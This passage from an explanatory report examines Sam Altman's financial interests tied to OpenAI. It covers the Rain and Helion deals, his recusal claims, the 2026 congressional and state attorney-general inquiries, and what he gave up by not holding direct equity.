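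The jury saw Toner's videotaped deposition in 2026. According to live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), she said that she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and that a pattern of behavior, rather than any one act, led to the firing. Their account of the deposition does not mention the fund. Lopatto and Field reported that Altman testified that he felt bad about "the misunderstandings" with the board. In that remark, he neither admitted nor denied failing to mention the fund.

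Hu reported that, according to OpenAI, the investigation after Altman's firing found no wrongdoing by him over product safety or the company's finances. That helps him against any suggestion that he took money he shouldn't have. But Toner had accused him of not disclosing information to the board, and the finding, as OpenAI described it, doesn't address that.

Altman had set himself a stricter standard. In a summer 2023 interview with The Information, which Mathews quotes, he said his approach to conflicts of interest was to avoid direct ones and "disclose everything". If the former directors are right, he fell short of that standard with the fund, even if he never stood to profit from it. The best test of their account would be the board's emails from D'Angelo's inquiry, which should show who was surprised and what Altman told the directors when they asked.

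## Altman's other financial interests in OpenAI's success

Altman also owns stakes in companies that sell to OpenAI or hope to. If OpenAI grows and spends more with them, his stakes become more valuable. These stakes are not equity in OpenAI, even indirectly, so they can't make his "no equity" statement false. They are more relevant to his other statement to Kennedy, that he was doing the job because he loved it.

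### The Rain chip agreement

Rain, the company that prompted Marcus to investigate, was a startup trying to build chips that do AI computations close to where the data is stored. Altman invested in its seed round in 2018, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a letter of intent to spend $51 million on Rain's chips once they were available, according to The Information. Data Center Dynamics, citing Wired, put Altman's personal investment at more than $1 million.

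OpenAI signed the letter about four years before the hearing, which settles Marcus's doubt about the timing. Altman was chief executive then, but it isn't clear how involved he was in the agreement.

The agreement was also weaker than Marcus's post implied. The letter was nonbinding and depended on a successful trial of the chips, and The Information reported that OpenAI never bought any. Rain later failed to find a buyer and lost almost all its staff. OpenAI bought some of Rain's patents. Altman probably made little or nothing from Rain.

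He couldn't have known that in 2023, and a letter from OpenAI may well have helped Rain raise money in the meantime. But most people wouldn't mention a stake of this size in a chip startup when asked if they make a lot of money. It would have been different if a senator had asked about conflicts of interest.

### Helion

Altman has far more money in Helion Energy, a Washington State company trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. He became its chairman in 2015 and invested $375 million in 2021, according to Bishop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s stake in Helion Energy draws scrutiny*, published on the technology site GeekWire. At the Musk trial, Altman confirmed that he owned roughly a third of the company. According to financial disclosures in the case, that stake was worth about $1.65 billion in late 2025.

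On the public record, Altman had a very large investment in Helion when he spoke to Kennedy, but Helion had no deal with OpenAI. The two companies signed an agreement in 2024, a year after the hearing, that gave OpenAI a chance to buy power from Helion. OpenAI has not bought any, and Helion has none to sell yet. The companies made a second agreement in March 2026, the month Altman left Helion's board.

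The more serious allegation concerns a later proposal. In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest roughly $500 million in Helion at a valuation of about $35 billion, more than six times its previous one. The deal would have set a new price for existing shares too, so Altman's one-third stake would have been worth nearly $12 billion on paper, a gain of about $10 billion before any dilution. He might never have been able to sell at that price, since no company has yet shown that fusion power can be profitable, but his possible gain was about 20 times what OpenAI would have spent.

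According to the same reporting, the idea "unnerved" some OpenAI employees, who stayed out of a Slack channel about it because they worried that their messages might end up in court. Wieder wrote in *Oversight chair seeks information from OpenAI's Sam Altman about potential financial conflicts* that the deal was still under discussion in May 2026.

### Disclosure and recusal

Altman confirmed on the stand that he has a $600 million stake in the payments company Stripe and is an investor in Reddit and the chipmaker Cerebras, all of which have deals with OpenAI, according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids*. According to disclosures in the case, his stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. Most of that value probably has little to do with OpenAI, since Stripe, for example, has many other customers.

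Altman answers the charge of self-dealing by saying that he told the board about his investments and stepped aside when he should. He testified that he had consistently recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion. When Molo asked what that meant, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms." That would still let him suggest a deal, and employees would find it hard to treat a suggestion from the chief executive like any other. He also conceded that he spent "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI securing energy and computing power, which he did while chairing an energy company.

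Altman took part in the negotiations with Reddit over a data deal worth $200 million. He said that the deal came out of mediation under threat of legal action, and that the board asked him to join because he had the most context. If so, the directors knew about his conflict of interest and accepted it, which is a respectable way to handle such a conflict.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, backed Altman in court, calling him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his involvement in other companies, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Business Dealings Under GOP Scrutiny Ahead of OpenAI’s IPO*. Taylor joined the board after Altman's firing, so he can't vouch for what Altman had disclosed by the time of the hearing. The Journal had earlier reported that the previous directors were troubled by how little they knew about Altman's investments. Both accounts could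 be true if being fired made Altman more careful.

The effectiveness of recusal also depends on who decides in Altman's place. The trial revealed that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, holds stakes in two startups that Altman backs and a percentage of Altman's family fund. Brockman would therefore be a poor choice to stand in for Altman on some of these deals. There is no public evidence that he stood in for Altman on Helion.

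### The inquiries of 2026

The Journal's reporting led to two official letters in May 2026. James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Altman on 8 May (House Oversight Committee, 2026). He said the committee was investigating whether companies use money from nonprofits to inflate the value of startups in which their own executives hold an interest, and gave Helion as an example.

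Comer asked for a briefing by 22 May from whoever at OpenAI oversaw the audit committee that the board set up, after Altman's return, to review conflicts of interest. He also asked for all documents since 2015 about that committee and about OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies by the same date. He did not ask Altman to testify, although The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* reported that he had. The letter doesn't mention the 2023 Senate hearing, so it would be wrong to call this an inquiry into whether Altman misled the Senate.

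Republican state attorneys general wrote to the SEC at about the same time. The Journal named six, from Florida, Montana, Nebraska, Iowa, West Virginia and Louisiana. The letter sent on 12 May came from ten, including those of Alabama, Arkansas, Idaho and Oklahoma, according to the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI*. They alleged "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely when it sells shares to the public. They said they were worried about state pension funds, which would probably be "forced buyers" of OpenAI shares because they invest through pooled funds that would include the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

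The attorneys general also objected in their letter that Altman has too little interest in OpenAI, because without direct equity his finances have "only limited alignment" with how the company performs. Marcus, by contrast, objected that Altman had more of an interest than he let on.

Neither letter appears to have led to any public result by early December 2026. The House committee has not published findings or any reply from OpenAI, and the SEC does not seem to have answered the attorneys general publicly. The SEC's silence is weak evidence of inaction, since the agency normally reviews a company's draft filings in private.

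Politics may explain some of the scrutiny. Comer had supported Musk's work at the Department of Government Efficiency, and The Wall Street Journal noted that Musk's critics accuse him and other rivals of trying to turn regulators against OpenAI. These are reasons to be wary of the letters' language, but Altman confirmed the main holdings under oath.

Officials later questioned OpenAI about other subjects that year. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general opened an investigation into user safety, data practices and child protection. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the October letter from House Democrats, which was about protecting whistleblowers. Neither should count as a further inquiry into Altman's finances.

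### Direct equity since the hearing

OpenAI has considered giving Altman shares. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company was discussing a 7% stake for him as part of a restructuring plan. Investors then valued OpenAI at around $150 billion, so the stake would have been worth more than $10 billion. Altman told employees that talk of a giant stake was untrue. Taylor said that the board had discussed paying Altman in equity but had not settled on a figure or made a decision. Both statements could be true if the board had discussed equity but the 7% figure came from somewhere else.

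OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced that the nonprofit had received a stake worth about $130 billion. Altman evidently received nothing, because a year later he told Vanity Fair that he still held no direct equity. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that he had only "this tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through the old Y Combinator investment.

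In the same interview, Altman called the decision not to take equity a mistake. He said that most people don't think about the world that way, and that going without equity had become a "big trust-destroying thing". In 2023, by contrast, having no equity had seemed to charm the senators. Altman said that he used to be very motivated by money but no longer wanted more "stuff". Asked whether he did the job for power, he said that this "would be closer to true", and added that the job was the most interesting and impactful in the world. This answer was fuller than the one he gave Kennedy, and close to what Marcus had already conceded about Altman's motives.

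No public IPO document yet shows what Altman holds. OpenAI filed its first paperwork confidentially in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), and Altman has since postponed the offering to 2027 (Garfinkle, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, 2026).

When the document comes out, it may reveal more about Helion than about Y Combinator. American rules require a company going public to describe its significant dealings with businesses in which its executives have a material interest. They also require a table of the shares its executives own, but the table counts only shares a person can vote or sell. A passive investor in a fund can't vote or sell the fund's shares, so the table could show zero for Altman even though he would profit if the shares rose.

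### What Altman gave up

The obvious defense of Altman is that a man who wanted to get rich from OpenAI would have taken shares in it. Brockman did, and his stake was worth nearly $30 billion in May 2026, according to a Reuters headline that the House Oversight Committee cited. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about 3.5% of the company. Altman was also a co-founder and became chief executive, so he could probably have had at least as much. Here is how that compares with the interests he does have:

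| Holding | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| A stake the size of Brockman's, which Altman does not have | $30 billion |
| About a third of Helion (late 2025) | $1.65 billion |
| Stripe | $600 million |
| Interest through Y Combinator, if his share of its holding is 1% to 10% | $51 million to $511 million |

Altman's holdings in the table total less than $3 billion, even with the highest figure for Y Combinator. Reddit and Cerebras would add to that, but he would need another $27 billion to match Brockman. He would still own most of these holdings if OpenAI closed tomorrow, so the part he owes to OpenAI's success is even smaller.

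The comparison also favors him on the 2023 figures, which are fairer to use. With OpenAI valued at $29 billion, a 3.5% stake would have been worth about $1 billion. His interest through Y Combinator was worth perhaps $2 million to $17 million, and he had put a little over $1 million into Rain. It is hard to conclude from those numbers that he was running OpenAI mainly for the money, so the defense is good evidence for his stated reason, "because I love it".

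The defense that Altman turned down a fortune has limits. When he declined shares in 2019, nobody knew they would be worth tens of billions of dollars, and he was already rich. He also hadn't given up the chance for good, as the 2024 discussions show. Nor does turning down a much larger sum settle whether he should have told Kennedy about the smaller Y Combinator stake.

The attorneys general imply that owning OpenAI shares would make Altman more careful with the company's money. That argument is weakest for Helion, where the proposed deal could have added about $10 billion to his wealth on paper. If he had owned 3.5% of OpenAI and the whole $500 million had been lost, his share of the loss would have been about $17.5 million, a tiny amount compared with his possible gain on Helion. Giving him equity would therefore do little to remove that conflict. OpenAI would still need directors who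 knew about his Helion stake and were willing to turn the deal down.
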